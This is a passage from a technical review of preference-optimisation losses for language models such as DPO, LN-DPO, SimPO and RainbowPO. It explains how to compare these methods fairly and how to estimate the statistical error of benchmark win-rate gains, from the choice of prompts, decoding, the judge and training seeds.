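Other results are more favourable to LN-DPO. _A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO_ (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO across many settings, on prompts unlike the training data. The three methods performed similarly at their best settings but very differently at others. LN-DPO was more stable than DPO across settings and produced shorter answers. *RainbowPO* found that length normalisation raised DPO's LC by 2.4 points on Llama 3 8B Instruct, even though the starting model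 had written the responses, as in Mistral-Instruct.

Evaluations of a new method meant to improve on SimPO should compare it with both LN-DPO and DPO. Without the LN-DPO comparison, readers can't tell whether the method's gain over DPO comes entirely from dividing by length, a one-line change to existing code.

### RainbowPO's component tests

The *RainbowPO* experiments started from Llama 3 8B Instruct and used UltraFeedback prompts with ArmoRM's labels, as in SimPO's v0.2 set-up. Zhao and colleagues trained for three epochs and added one component at a time, first to DPO and then to LN-DPO. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the LC changed as follows:

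| Component | Added to DPO | Added to LN-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Length normalisation | +2.39 | – |
| Mixed reference: a blend of the reference model's margin and a fixed one | −1.70 | +3.18 |
| Contextual scaling: a weight for each prompt based on the model's uncertainty | −0.74 | +1.65 |
| Fixed reward margin | −0.18 | −1.50 |
| Rejection sampling | +0.99 | −1.05 |
| Supervised term | – | −4.37 |

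The effects of three of the components changed sign depending on whether the loss already had length normalisation. Testing a component on plain DPO therefore gives only weak evidence of what it would do in another loss.

RainbowPO combines length normalisation, the mixed reference and contextual scaling. As Zhao and colleagues built up the method, its LC win rate rose from 41.9% to 51.7%. About 1.1 points of that gain came from the optimiser rather than the loss, because they also changed the warm-up, the early part of training in which the learning rate climbs to its full value. They tuned greedily, adjusting the most important parameter after each addition while leaving the learning rate fixed, and each round gave them another chance to keep a lucky result.

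DPO, the comparison method, also improved with more tuning. In the component tests, it scored 41.9% and length-normalised DPO (LN-DPO) scored 44.3%. Zhao and colleagues later tuned DPO further for a comparison with RainbowPO, and it reached 43.7%. Measured against this higher score, the gain from length normalisation shrinks from 2.4 points to 0.6.

RainbowPO's gain over SimPO depends heavily on how long the models are trained. After one epoch the two were almost equal, at 48.1% and 48.0%. After three, RainbowPO led 51.7% to 48.4%. With a second judge, Llama 3 70B, SimPO led by 0.6 points after one epoch and RainbowPO led by 3.0 after three. RainbowPO therefore seems to benefit more from extra epochs, which is useful when preference data are scarce.

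Meng and colleagues' own score for SimPO was 53.7%, using the same starting model, prompts and labelling model. That is two points above RainbowPO's score, but the two teams' scores for the untrained starting model differ by three points, so the two-point gap doesn't prove that SimPO is better. This is why a new method's score shouldn't be compared with one that another team published.

### Tuning each method or fixing shared settings

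Giving every method the same settings takes little compute and leaves researchers few chances to select a lucky result. It can still be unfair, because a setting that suits one loss may not suit another. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, for example, SimPO led DPO by 10.0 points after one epoch and by 4.8 after three, with some extra tuning of both methods in the longer runs. Comparing the methods only after one epoch would have roughly doubled SimPO's reported gain.

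Sharing β between methods makes even less sense, since it multiplies a sum over tokens in DPO and a per-token average in SimPO. The best learning rate also varies by starting model. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO did best at 10⁻⁶ on Llama 3.1 8B and at 3 × 10⁻⁷ on Mistral 7B, the highest and lowest values they considered.

The case against tuning everything is that many users can't afford it. Ahrabian and colleagues point out that a grid search is often impractical, and ask instead which method is more likely to give good results without one. Two methods with the same best score can differ greatly in how likely they are to do well without a grid search. A user who can afford only one training run should prefer the method whose typical configuration does well.

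Researchers can answer both questions with the same set of runs. The best configuration's score on new prompts estimates what a method can achieve with careful tuning. The median score over all configurations gives some idea of what to expect without careful tuning, although it depends on how sensibly the researchers chose the search ranges.

To test a claim about loss functions, researchers should tune the settings that interact with the loss, including learning rate, number of epochs, β and γ. They should use the same starting model, supervised phase, preference pairs, chat template and evaluation software for every method. Decoding temperature should also be the same, unless they tune it for each method with equal effort.

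### A protocol for a fair comparison

1. Train DPO, LN-DPO, SimPO and the new method from one starting model on one set of labelled pairs. Before any training, evaluate the starting model and compare its score with published ones. A gap of three points, like the one for Llama 3 8B Instruct, is a reason to check the template, temperature and software versions first.

2. Give each method the same number of runs. With 24 runs each, draw random combinations from the chosen ranges instead of filling a grid, so that a method with an extra parameter gets no extra runs. Four methods need 96 runs. Gorbatovski and colleagues needed three to six hours per run on eight processors, which would make the total 96 to 192 GPU-days. Keep a few of the 24 runs in reserve for extending a range when the best value lies at its edge.

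3. Choose settings on separate development prompts. A few hundred held-out prompts of the same general kind will do, provided that none of them appear in the training data or the final benchmark. Have the judge score the answers, since accuracy on held-out preference pairs can point to the wrong setting.

4. Set a limit on lost capabilities before looking at any win rates. One possible rule rejects any configuration that falls more than two points below the starting model on GSM8K or MMLU. Of the three SimPO models in the learning-rate table, this rule would keep the ones that scored 38.8% and 44.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and reject the one that scored 53.7%. Apply the same limit to every method.

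5. Retrain each method's chosen configuration with new training seeds, then run the final benchmarks once. If the results lead to another round of tuning, those prompts have become development prompts, and the final comparison needs new ones.

6. Publish the search ranges, the chosen settings for every method, and the development scores of all the runs, including failed ones. Readers can then see whether a comparison method's best value was at the edge of its range and whether the new method's lead depends on a single configuration.

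## Estimating the error from a limited set of prompts

Even when researchers have trained and tuned every method with equal care, the scores depend on which prompts the benchmark contains. A different set of 805 prompts of the same kind as AlpacaEval's would give each model a slightly different win rate, and a gain of two or three points could grow, shrink or change sign. Researchers can estimate the size of this effect from the verdicts of a single run.

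### The standard error of a raw win rate

The calculation treats the prompts as a random sample from a much larger population of similar prompts, which Anthropic calls a "question universe". Let f_i be the judge's preference for the trained model on prompt i, N the number of prompts and σ² the variance of the preferences across the population. If the prompts are independent, the variances of the individual terms add up:

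$$\text{Var}(\bar f)=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{Var}(f_i)=\frac{\sigma^2}{N},\qquad \text{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt N}$$

Here f̄ is the average preference and s is the standard deviation of the observed preferences, which estimates the unknown σ. By the central limit theorem, averages over many prompts are roughly normally distributed, so about 95% of such benchmarks would give a win rate within 1.96 standard errors of the true one.

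The invented five-prompt benchmark had preferences of 0.90, 0.20, 0.65, 0.05 and 0.40. Their standard deviation is 0.34, and dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 15 points. With the same spread over 805 prompts, the standard error would be 1.2 points. Because of the square root, halving the error requires four times as many prompts.

If the judge gave only wins and losses, σ² would be p(1 − p), where p is the win rate as a fraction. At a 40% win rate, the standard error would be 1.7 points. Preferences between 0 and 1 vary less than wins and losses with the same average, so 1.7 points is the maximum at that win rate. On AlpacaEval's first version, which counted wins and losses, a model that scored 41.2% had a standard error of 1.7. SimPO's 40.5% on AlpacaEval 2, which uses continuous preferences, has a standard error of 1.4. Reducing the error from 1.7 to 1.4 with wins and losses alone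 would take about 50% more prompts.

The formula underestimates the error when prompts come in related groups, because ten near-identical recipe requests carry less information than ten unrelated questions. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) offers a correction for such clusters and advises researchers to report the number of questions and the standard error with each score. In its example, one model leads another by 3.1 points on the 164 questions of HumanEval, a programming test, and trails by 2.5 points on the 5,000 questions of MATH. The MATH difference is smaller but is much stronger evidence, because the standard errors are about 0.7 points on MATH and 3 on HumanEval.

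### SimPO's "STD" column

In their detailed results, Meng and colleagues include a column headed "STD", which they define as the standard deviation of the win rate. The value is 1.4 for both DPO and SimPO in the Llama-3-Instruct set-up. This is almost certainly the standard error that AlpacaEval prints, which depends only on one trained model's preferences across the prompts, though a reader could easily mistake it for the spread of scores over several training runs.

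The numbers support this reading. If the column held the standard deviation of the individual preferences, SimPO's entry would be about 40 points (1.4 × √805 = 39.7), not 1.4. Nearly every entry is between 80% and 95% of the ceiling √(p(1 − p)/805), from 0.7 for a model that scored 4.6% to 1.4 for SimPO. There is no reason for the spread between training runs to follow that formula. The one entry that doesn't fit is for the supervised fine-tuned Mistral-Base model, whose "STD" of 1.1 is above the ceiling of 0.85 for its 6.2% win rate, so that entry is probably a mistake.

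The column therefore says nothing about what would happen if Meng and colleagues trained SimPO again with a different seed.

### The standard error of a gain

If two methods answered separate sets of prompts, their errors would be independent, and the variances of their scores would add:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{unpaired}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2}$$

With 1.4 points for each method, the error of the gain is 2.0. But DPO and SimPO answer the same 805 prompts and face the same opponent answers. If the opponent's answer to a prompt is poor, both methods tend to do well there, and subtracting one preference from the other removes this shared effect. A paired comparison uses the per-prompt differences d_i = a_i − b_i, where a_i and b_i are the two methods' preferences:

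$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac{s_d}{\sqrt N}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

Here s_d is the standard deviation of the differences, and ρ is the correlation between the two methods' preferences across prompts. When the methods succeed and fail on the same prompts more often, ρ is higher and the error is smaller.

Published averages and standard errors don't reveal ρ. In this invented example, method B has the same four preferences in both cases, but on different prompts:

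| Prompt | Method A | Method B, case 1 | Method B, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Win rate | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Standard error of the win rate | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Paired standard error of A's gain | – | 0 | 31 |

A paper would report the same scores and errors in both cases. In case 1, A leads by 0.1 on every prompt. In case 2, its lead comes from two large wins that outweigh two large losses, and another four prompts could easily reverse it. Only the per-prompt preferences distinguish the cases. AlpacaEval saves them in a file beside the leaderboard, so anyone who has run the benchmark on both models can do the paired calculation.

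Readers who have only the published table need a guess for ρ. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared language models on tests with right and wrong answers and found that the paired error of a gain is usually about as large as the standard error of one model's score. When both scores have the same standard error, this corresponds to ρ = 0.5. Nobody has shown that the rule holds for judged preferences, so 0.5 is a working assumption. Two models trained from the same starting point on the same data may well have a higher correlation.

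If a judge has compared the two methods' answers directly, each verdict is already a paired comparison. With plain wins and losses, dividing the difference between them by the square root of their total gives z, the number of standard errors between the result and a tie. If SimPO beat DPO on 430 prompts and lost on 375, z would be 55/√805, or 1.94, just short of the 1.96 that researchers conventionally require to call a result statistically significant. Two equally good methods would differ by at least 1.96 standard errors, in either direction, only 5% of the time.

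### SimPO against DPO

On Llama-3-Instruct, SimPO's raw win rate was 40.5% and DPO's was 37.9%, a gain of 2.6 points. In an unpaired comparison, the standard error of the gain is 2.0 points, so z is 1.3 and the 95% interval runs from −1.3 to 6.5 points. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good, is 0.19. If ρ is 0.5, the standard error falls to 1.4, z rises to 1.9, and the p-value falls to 0.06. The gain would be significant if the correlation were about 0.55 or higher, so we can't tell from the published table whether it is.

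The same arithmetic gives a clearer answer in the other set-ups:

| Set-up | Gain in raw win rate | Unpaired error | z | Error if ρ = 0.5 | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 8.3 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 1.1 | 7.5 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 9.9 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 1.4 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3-Base | 4.8 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

On Mistral-Base, SimPO scored 20.8% and DPO 12.5%. Even in the unpaired calculation, the gain is more than five standard errors above zero, so the choice of prompts is not a plausible explanation for it. The gain could still be partly due to a lucky training run or a more thorough search for settings, which this test doesn't cover.

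Arena-Hard gives the same contrast. On Llama-3-Instruct, SimPO scored 33.8%, with a 95% interval of 32.0 to 35.9, and DPO scored 32.6%, with an interval of 30.3 to 34.8. Dividing the width of each interval by 2 × 1.96 gives standard errors of about 1.0 and 1.1. The unpaired standard error of the 1.2-point gain is 1.5, so z is 0.8. If ρ is 0.5, z is still only 1.1.

But those intervals look too narrow. At a win rate of 34%, 500 independent wins and losses would give a standard error of 2.1 points, and 1,000 would give 1.5. Arena-Hard judges each pair of answers twice, so its 1,000 verdicts are not independent. Graded verdicts can reduce the error, but probably not by half. If the win-loss error for 500 prompts is more accurate, z for Llama-3-Instruct drops to 0.4. For Mistral-Base, where SimPO led by 16.6% to 10.4%, the same correction reduces z from 6.6 to 2.9, which is still significant.

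SimPO raised the length-controlled win rate (LC) on Llama-3-Instruct by 4.4 points, from 40.3% to 44.7%. The "STD" column describes the raw win rate, so testing the LC gain requires further assumptions. If the LC scores also had standard errors of 1.4 points, the gain would be significant both in an unpaired test (z = 2.2) and in a paired test with ρ = 0.5 (z = 3.1). But the errors could be larger, because estimating each model's length coefficient adds uncertainty. The gain would stop being significant in the unpaired test if the errors were above 1.6 points, and in the paired test if they were above about 2.2. Both tests also assume that the regression correctly removes the effect of length.

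### Overlapping intervals

A gain can be statistically significant even when the two models' confidence intervals overlap, because checking for overlap is stricter than testing the gain itself. Readers often overlook this and conclude from an overlap that the difference could be chance. They could make this mistake with SimPO and DPO on Llama-3-Instruct, where SimPO's 95% interval runs from 37.8% to 43.2% and DPO's from 35.2% to 40.6%.

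With standard errors of 1.4, the intervals separate only when the gain exceeds 1.96 × (1.4 + 1.4), or 5.5 points. Adding the standard errors assumes that one score is too high by as much as the other is too low. Independent errors rarely combine that way, so the formula for the gain's standard error adds their squares. A gain of 3.9 points is enough for significance in an unpaired test, and 2.7 points is enough in a paired test with ρ at 0.5. With a gain of 4.5 points, the intervals would overlap, but z would be 2.3 unpaired and 3.2 paired.

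If the intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant as long as ρ isn't negative, but if they do overlap, it may or may not be significant. Checking whether DPO's score lies inside SimPO's interval is no better, because it ignores the uncertainty in DPO's score.

### The smallest detectable gain

A benchmark may be too small to detect a real difference between two methods, so a non-significant result doesn't show that they are equally good. A test's power is the probability that it gives a significant result when the true gain is a stated size. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power.

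Suppose the true gain is δ. The measured gain varies around δ with standard error SE, and it is significant when it exceeds 1.96 SE. For this to happen 80% of the time, δ must be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because a normal variable exceeds its mean minus 0.84 standard deviations with 80% probability. So

$$\delta=(1.96+0.84)\,\text{SE}=2.8\,\text{SE}$$

For two models with standard errors of 1.4 points, the results depend on ρ as follows:

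| ρ | Error of the gain | z for a gain of 2.6 | p-value | Smallest gain detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unpaired) | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.19 | 5.5 |
| 0.25 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.13 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 3.9 |
| 0.75 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 0.01 | 2.8 |

If SimPO's true gain on Llama-3-Instruct were 2.6 points, an unpaired test would detect it 26% of the time, and a paired test with ρ = 0.5 would detect it 46% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,700 prompts unpaired or 1,800 paired. Lower scores have smaller standard errors. For scores around 15%, the standard error is 1.1 points, and the detectable gain falls to 4.4 points unpaired and 3.1 paired.

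### Bootstrapping a length-controlled gain

Wang shows that bootstrapping over the prompts gives the same error estimate for a raw gain as the variance formula, so the bootstrap is unnecessary there. The error in an LC gain is harder to estimate because the gain comes from two fitted regressions.

AlpacaEval's documentation defines its standard error as that of the preferences averaged over the prompts. That is an error for the raw win rate, and placing it beside an LC score would be a mistake. Nor is it enough to calculate the spread of the regression's predictions across prompts. If the instruction term were zero, the regression would predict the same preference at equal length for every prompt, and this shortcut would give an error of zero, however uncertain the fit was. A bootstrap of the LC gain therefore has to refit the regressions each time:

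1. For each prompt, collect both methods' preferences, both length differences from the opponent's answer, and the shared prompt difficulty γ.
2. Draw 805 prompts at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all. Keep the two methods' results for a prompt together, since drawing them separately would throw away the pairing.
3. Refit θ, φ and ψ for each method on the new sample. Recalculate the standard deviation that scales the length differences, set the length term to zero, and average the predictions to get two LC win rates.
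4. Record the difference between them, and repeat the procedure 2,000 times.

The standard deviation of the 2,000 differences is the standard error of the LC gain. The range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile gives a 95% interval.

Dubois and colleagues use cross-validation to guard against overfitting, but if copies of one prompt land in both the fitting part and the testing part, the test becomes too easy and may favour too weak a penalty on the coefficients. Two ways to avoid this are to keep all copies of a prompt in the same part, or to choose the penalties once on the original data and hold them fixed. The difficulties γ can stay frozen, as they do when AlpacaEval adds a new model, because they are estimated from verdicts on more than 120 models and two new methods would hardly change them.

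### Noise from decoding and from the judge

A language model that samples its answers will write a different one each time, and the judge may prefer one answer to the next. Wang separates this variation from the effect of the prompts. For a model A answering prompt x with random seed ε,

$$\text{Var}_{x,\varepsilon}[A]=\underbrace{\text{Var}_x\big[\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[A]\big]}_{\text{prompts}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Var}_\varepsilon[A]\big]}_{\text{decoding}}$$

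The prompt part measures how much the model's expected score varies across prompts. The decoding part measures how much its score varies when it answers the same prompt repeatedly. Wang calls these data noise and prediction noise. The same split applies to the score difference between two models.

Wang applied it to every pair of models with available question-level results, more than 100,000 pairs over many tests. MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, had about 1,000 answers per model and problem. The total error of a comparison was easy to predict from the models' accuracy, which is where the rule of thumb for ρ comes from. Decoding usually contributed more to this error than the choice of questions did. On MATH500, the prompt part of the standard error was typically less than half as large as the decoding part.

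Pairing and averaging over repeated answers therefore work best together. Wang gives these typical figures for HumanEval:

| Comparison on HumanEval | Standard error of the gain | Gain needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

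How much of the error comes from the choice of prompts and how much from decoding depends on the sampling temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prompts contributed more at a temperature of 0.2 and decoding contributed more at 0.8, while the total error stayed about the same. Meng and colleagues sampled their Llama 3 models' AlpacaEval answers at 0.9, so decoding may account for much of the error in their scores.

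The 1.4-point standard error already includes this decoding noise. With one sampled answer per prompt, the spread of the 805 preferences reflects both parts, so adding a separate allowance for decoding would count it twice. Sampling K answers per prompt from each method can reduce it, though:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{D+P/K}{N}}$$

Let D be the prompt part of the variance of the difference between two methods, and P the decoding part. Suppose the paired error is 1.4 points with one answer per prompt, and P is four times D, which means the prompt part of the standard error is half the decoding part. Five answers per prompt would then reduce the error to 0.84 points and the detectable gain from 3.9 to 2.4, less than SimPO's 2.6. If D and P were equal, five answers would reduce the detectable gain only to 3.0. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so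 the split for judged preferences is unknown and researchers have to measure it.

A common way to measure decoding noise is to run the whole benchmark five times and take the standard deviation of the five scores. This leaves out the error from using a limited set of prompts, and five numbers give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. Calculating the variance of the five answers' scores within each prompt and then averaging over prompts gives a much more precise estimate of decoding noise from the same data. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the within-question results.

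Estimating D needs a correction, because an average of only a few answers still contains some decoding noise:

$$\hat D=\text{Var}_x\big(\bar a_x-\bar b_x\big)-\frac{1}{K}\,\text{mean}_x\big(s_{a,x}^2+s_{b,x}^2\big)$$

Here ā_x and b̄_x are the average scores of each method's K answers to prompt x, and s²_{a,x} and s²_{b,x} are the sample variances of those scores. On MATH500 with five answers per question, leaving out the correction gave a typical error of 70% in the estimated variance, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

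Arena-Hard uses greedy decoding, which avoids random sampling, but a gain measured this way may differ from the gain users see at a normal temperature.

The judge also adds noise, since its verdict can change with the order of the answers or with its own sampling. Wang doesn't measure this noise, but AlpacaEval's documentation gives some idea of its size. Its maintainers collected four verdicts on each of about 650 prompts. A single verdict from a GPT-4 judge differed from the majority of the other three 14.6% of the time, while a single human's differed 34.3% of the time. Averaging over sampled answers, each with a new verdict, reduces this noise along with the decoding noise. Rerunning the judge on the same answers measures the judge's noise only if AlpacaEval's cache is switched off, because otherwise AlpacaEval returns the verdict it saved for each pair.

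Repeating a judgment doesn't remove errors that the judge makes consistently. On 28.4% of the prompts, the GPT-4 judge's most common verdict differed from the most common human one. A Llama 3 judge was more consistent, with single verdicts differing from its own majority verdict only 8.2% of the time, but it disagreed with the human majority more often, on 32.3% of prompts.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

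A standard error describes how far a win rate may be from the win rate the same judge would give on unlimited prompts. If the judge systematically disagrees with people, adding prompts reduces the standard error but doesn't remove the judge's bias. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this bias with a sample of human labels.

Their method applies to yes-or-no judgments, so AlpacaEval's continuous preferences have to become wins and losses first. Let θ be the share of prompts on which people prefer the trained model's answer to the opponent's. (This is again a different θ from the ones in the losses and the length regression.) The judge's sensitivity q₁ is the probability that it picks the trained model's answer when people do, and its specificity q₀ is the probability that it picks the opponent's answer when people do. The expected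 share of wins according to the judge is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p]=q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for θ and using estimated error rates gives the corrected win rate:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p-(1-\hat q_0)}{\hat q_1-(1-\hat q_0)}$$

Suppose people prefer the trained model on 400 of 1,000 prompts, and that q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7. The judge correctly counts 360 of the model's 400 true wins and wrongly counts 180 of its 600 true losses as wins. The raw win rate is therefore 54%, and the correction gives (0.54 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 0.40, the true win rate. With a million prompts, the expected raw win rate would still be 54%, because it doesn't depend on the number of prompts.

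The correction matters less for a gain when the judge has the same error rates for both methods. If we treat SimPO's 40.5% and DPO's 37.9% as shares of wins for illustration, the same q₁ and q₀ as before give corrected scores of 17.5% and 13.2%. The correction increases the gain from 2.6 to 4.3 points, but it increases the standard error by the same factor, so z is unchanged. But if the judge is slightly better at rejecting DPO's weaker answers, with a specificity of 0.73 instead of 0.70, DPO's corrected score is 17.3% and nearly the whole gain disappears. Training on AI-labelled preferences could plausibly produce a difference of this size if it made some methods' answers more appealing to the judge than to people.

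Estimating q₁ and q₀ takes a calibration set, meaning comparisons that both people and the judge have labelled. Its precision limits that of the corrected score:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{V_p+(1-\hat\theta)^2\,V_0+\hat\theta^2\,V_1}{J^2}$$

J is the denominator of the correction, q̂₁ − (1 − q̂₀), and V_p, V_0 and V_1 are the variances of p̂, q̂₀ and q̂₁. Each variance is v(1 − v)/k, where v is the estimated share and k is the number of comparisons used to estimate it. For p̂, k is the number of benchmark prompts. For q̂₀, it is the number of calibration comparisons in which people preferred the opponent, and for q̂₁, the number in which they preferred the trained model. In the 54% example, with 805 prompts and 100 human labels of each kind, the standard error of the corrected win rate is 5.8 points. Unlimited prompts would reduce it only to 5.0, because the remaining error comes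 from the human labels. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels keep the confidence interval narrower than 10 points, but the corrected score there is zero, so the interval extends only upward.

Labels help more where they remove more uncertainty, so Lee and colleagues use a pilot of about ten labels of each kind to decide how to divide the rest. In the 54% example, about 139 of 200 labels should go to comparisons that the opponent won, which lowers the standard error with unlimited prompts from 5.0 to about 4.7. Finding out whether the judge's specificity really differs by three points between DPO and SimPO takes many more labels. For that difference to equal two standard errors, each method would need roughly 1,800 comparisons in which people preferred the opponent.

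Lee and colleagues show that their estimate remains unbiased when the calibration set and the benchmark have different proportions of good answers, but the judge's sensitivity and specificity must be the same in both. Labels collected on DPO's answers can't reveal errors the judge makes only on the new method's answers, so the calibration set needs answers from both methods. The labellers also need a rule for settling disagreements, such as a majority vote, because the correction treats the human label as the truth.

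## Measuring variation between training runs

The errors calculated so far apply to finished models. A claim that SimPO beats DPO is about two training procedures, so its error must also include variation between training runs.

### What a training seed changes

When researchers fine-tune all of a model's parameters, the seed mainly sets the order of the preference pairs. Many teams save memory with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters. Some of these parameters start at random values, which the seed also determines.

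Changing only the initial weights or only the data order can produce most of the variation between runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained small language models from scratch, with five runs per condition. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent, they would have combined to about 0.0105. A small early difference, whatever its cause, seems to be enough to make runs end with different losses. Full fine-tuning with DPO or SimPO may therefore vary a good deal between seeds, even though every run starts from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model).

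Sampling more answers from one checkpoint doesn't measure variation between training runs. Suppose a lucky data order raises a SimPO model's expected win rate by 1.5 points. Averaging over five answers to every prompt would still overestimate SimPO's usual win rate by 1.5 points, because all five come from the same lucky run. Averaging over checkpoints has a similar limit. Wang averaged results over five consecutive checkpoints on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, which raised z for the difference between two training runs from 1.7 to 3.5. This compares those two runs more precisely, but each run still has only one seed.

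Changing the sampling temperature can separate the randomness of training from that of sampling. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports harmfulness scores for five models per setting, fine-tuned on the same data with different seeds. At temperature 0, the scores differed only because of training, while at 0.7 both training and sampling added randomness. The largest spread was for a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored between 0.73 and 0.82 depending on the seed.

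### The error of a gain with several runs per method

Suppose researchers train each method K times and compare the average win rates. Let τ_A and τ_B be the standard deviations of the two methods' win rates across training runs, and SE_prompt the paired prompt error from the previous section. The variances add:

$$\text{SE}(K)=\sqrt{\frac{\tau_A^2+\tau_B^2}{K}+\text{SE}_{\text{prompt}}^2}$$

More runs shrink the first term but not the second, because every run answers the same prompts. If both methods have a run deviation of 1.5 points, which is an assumption, and the prompt error is 1.4, one run each gives

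$$\sqrt{1.5^2+1.5^2+1.4^2}=2.5$$

| Runs per method | Error from training runs | Total error of the gain | Smallest gain detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| unlimited | 0 | 1.4 | 3.9 |

SimPO's 4.4-point gain in length-controlled win rate on Llama-3-Instruct is 3.1 standard errors if the prompts are the only source of error. The gain is only 1.7 standard errors if we also include these deviations between training runs, with one run per method.

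The table slightly understates how much extra runs reduce the error. Part of the 1.4 is decoding noise, which shrinks with more runs because each run produces a new set of answers. If decoding made up four-fifths of the prompt variance, five runs per method would bring the total error down to 1.3 points instead of 1.7.

### How much runs vary in practice

This calculation requires the spread of AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard scores when researchers retrain models with DPO and SimPO under several seeds, but few published studies report it. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) says that comparisons across seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

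The closest match is *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025), which trained Llama 3 8B with SimPO under three seeds and reported the mean and standard deviation of its AlpacaEval win rate. It compared methods of choosing a third of the training data, and the same method came out best on average. This is useful evidence about the data, but every model used SimPO's loss, so it can't show how stable SimPO's lead over DPO is.

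*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports judged win rates for DPO over three seeds, although the training was online, with the model writing new responses as it learned. With GPT-5 mini as judge, a Llama model with three billion parameters averaged 85.5% on harmlessness, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Other standard deviations ranged from 1.3 to 38.7 points. A failed run probably explains the largest, since two runs at 96% and one at 29% would give a similar mean and standard deviation. A formula based on a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points doesn't allow for such failures.

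Results on other tasks show that the standard deviation between training runs varies too much to be borrowed from another benchmark. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), the variance of accuracy over five seeds ranged from 0.07 on one language task to 18.22 on another, or standard deviations of 0.3 and 4.3 points. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers changed only the LoRA initialisation and the data order, and used greedy decoding throughout. The sampling error on their 1,000-question benchmark was ±3.4 points, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large.

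Scores from separate teams give another rough check. *AlphaPO* (2025), which introduced a variant of SimPO with a differently shaped reward, reports its own SimPO scores. For Mistral-Instruct, Llama-3-Instruct and the Llama set-up with ArmoRM labels, these are 2.0 to 2.7 points below the length-controlled win rates that Meng and colleagues published. Differences in tuning and software probably account for some of the gap. The AlphaPO scores also come from each method's best run, so they are a poor guide to a typical one.

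### Twenty DPO variants with five seeds each

By far the largest set of repeated runs comes from *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* by Xiaoyi Li (2026), who is not the Li of the Arena-Hard paper. Li built OXRL, a framework in which 51 training algorithms share the same data handling, optimiser and evaluation code, and used it for about 240 training runs. In the most relevant experiment, Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct model with DPO and 19 other losses, using five seeds for each. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at GSM8K's training problems. Li tested the trained models on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, with greedy decoding and no judge model.

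| Loss | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP, a weighted form of DPO | 53.6 | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

Taken alone, ORPO's p-value of 0.013 would count as significant. But Li ran 19 such tests, one for each loss compared with DPO. If all 19 losses were exactly as good as DPO and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be

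$$1-0.95^{19}=0.62$$

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/19 = 0.0026. This keeps the chance of at least one false positive at 5% or less, because that chance can't exceed the sum of the chances for each test. The limit holds even when the tests are related, as they are here because they all use the same DPO runs. ORPO and DPOP don't meet the corrected threshold. SimPO is the only loss that does, and it is worse than DPO.

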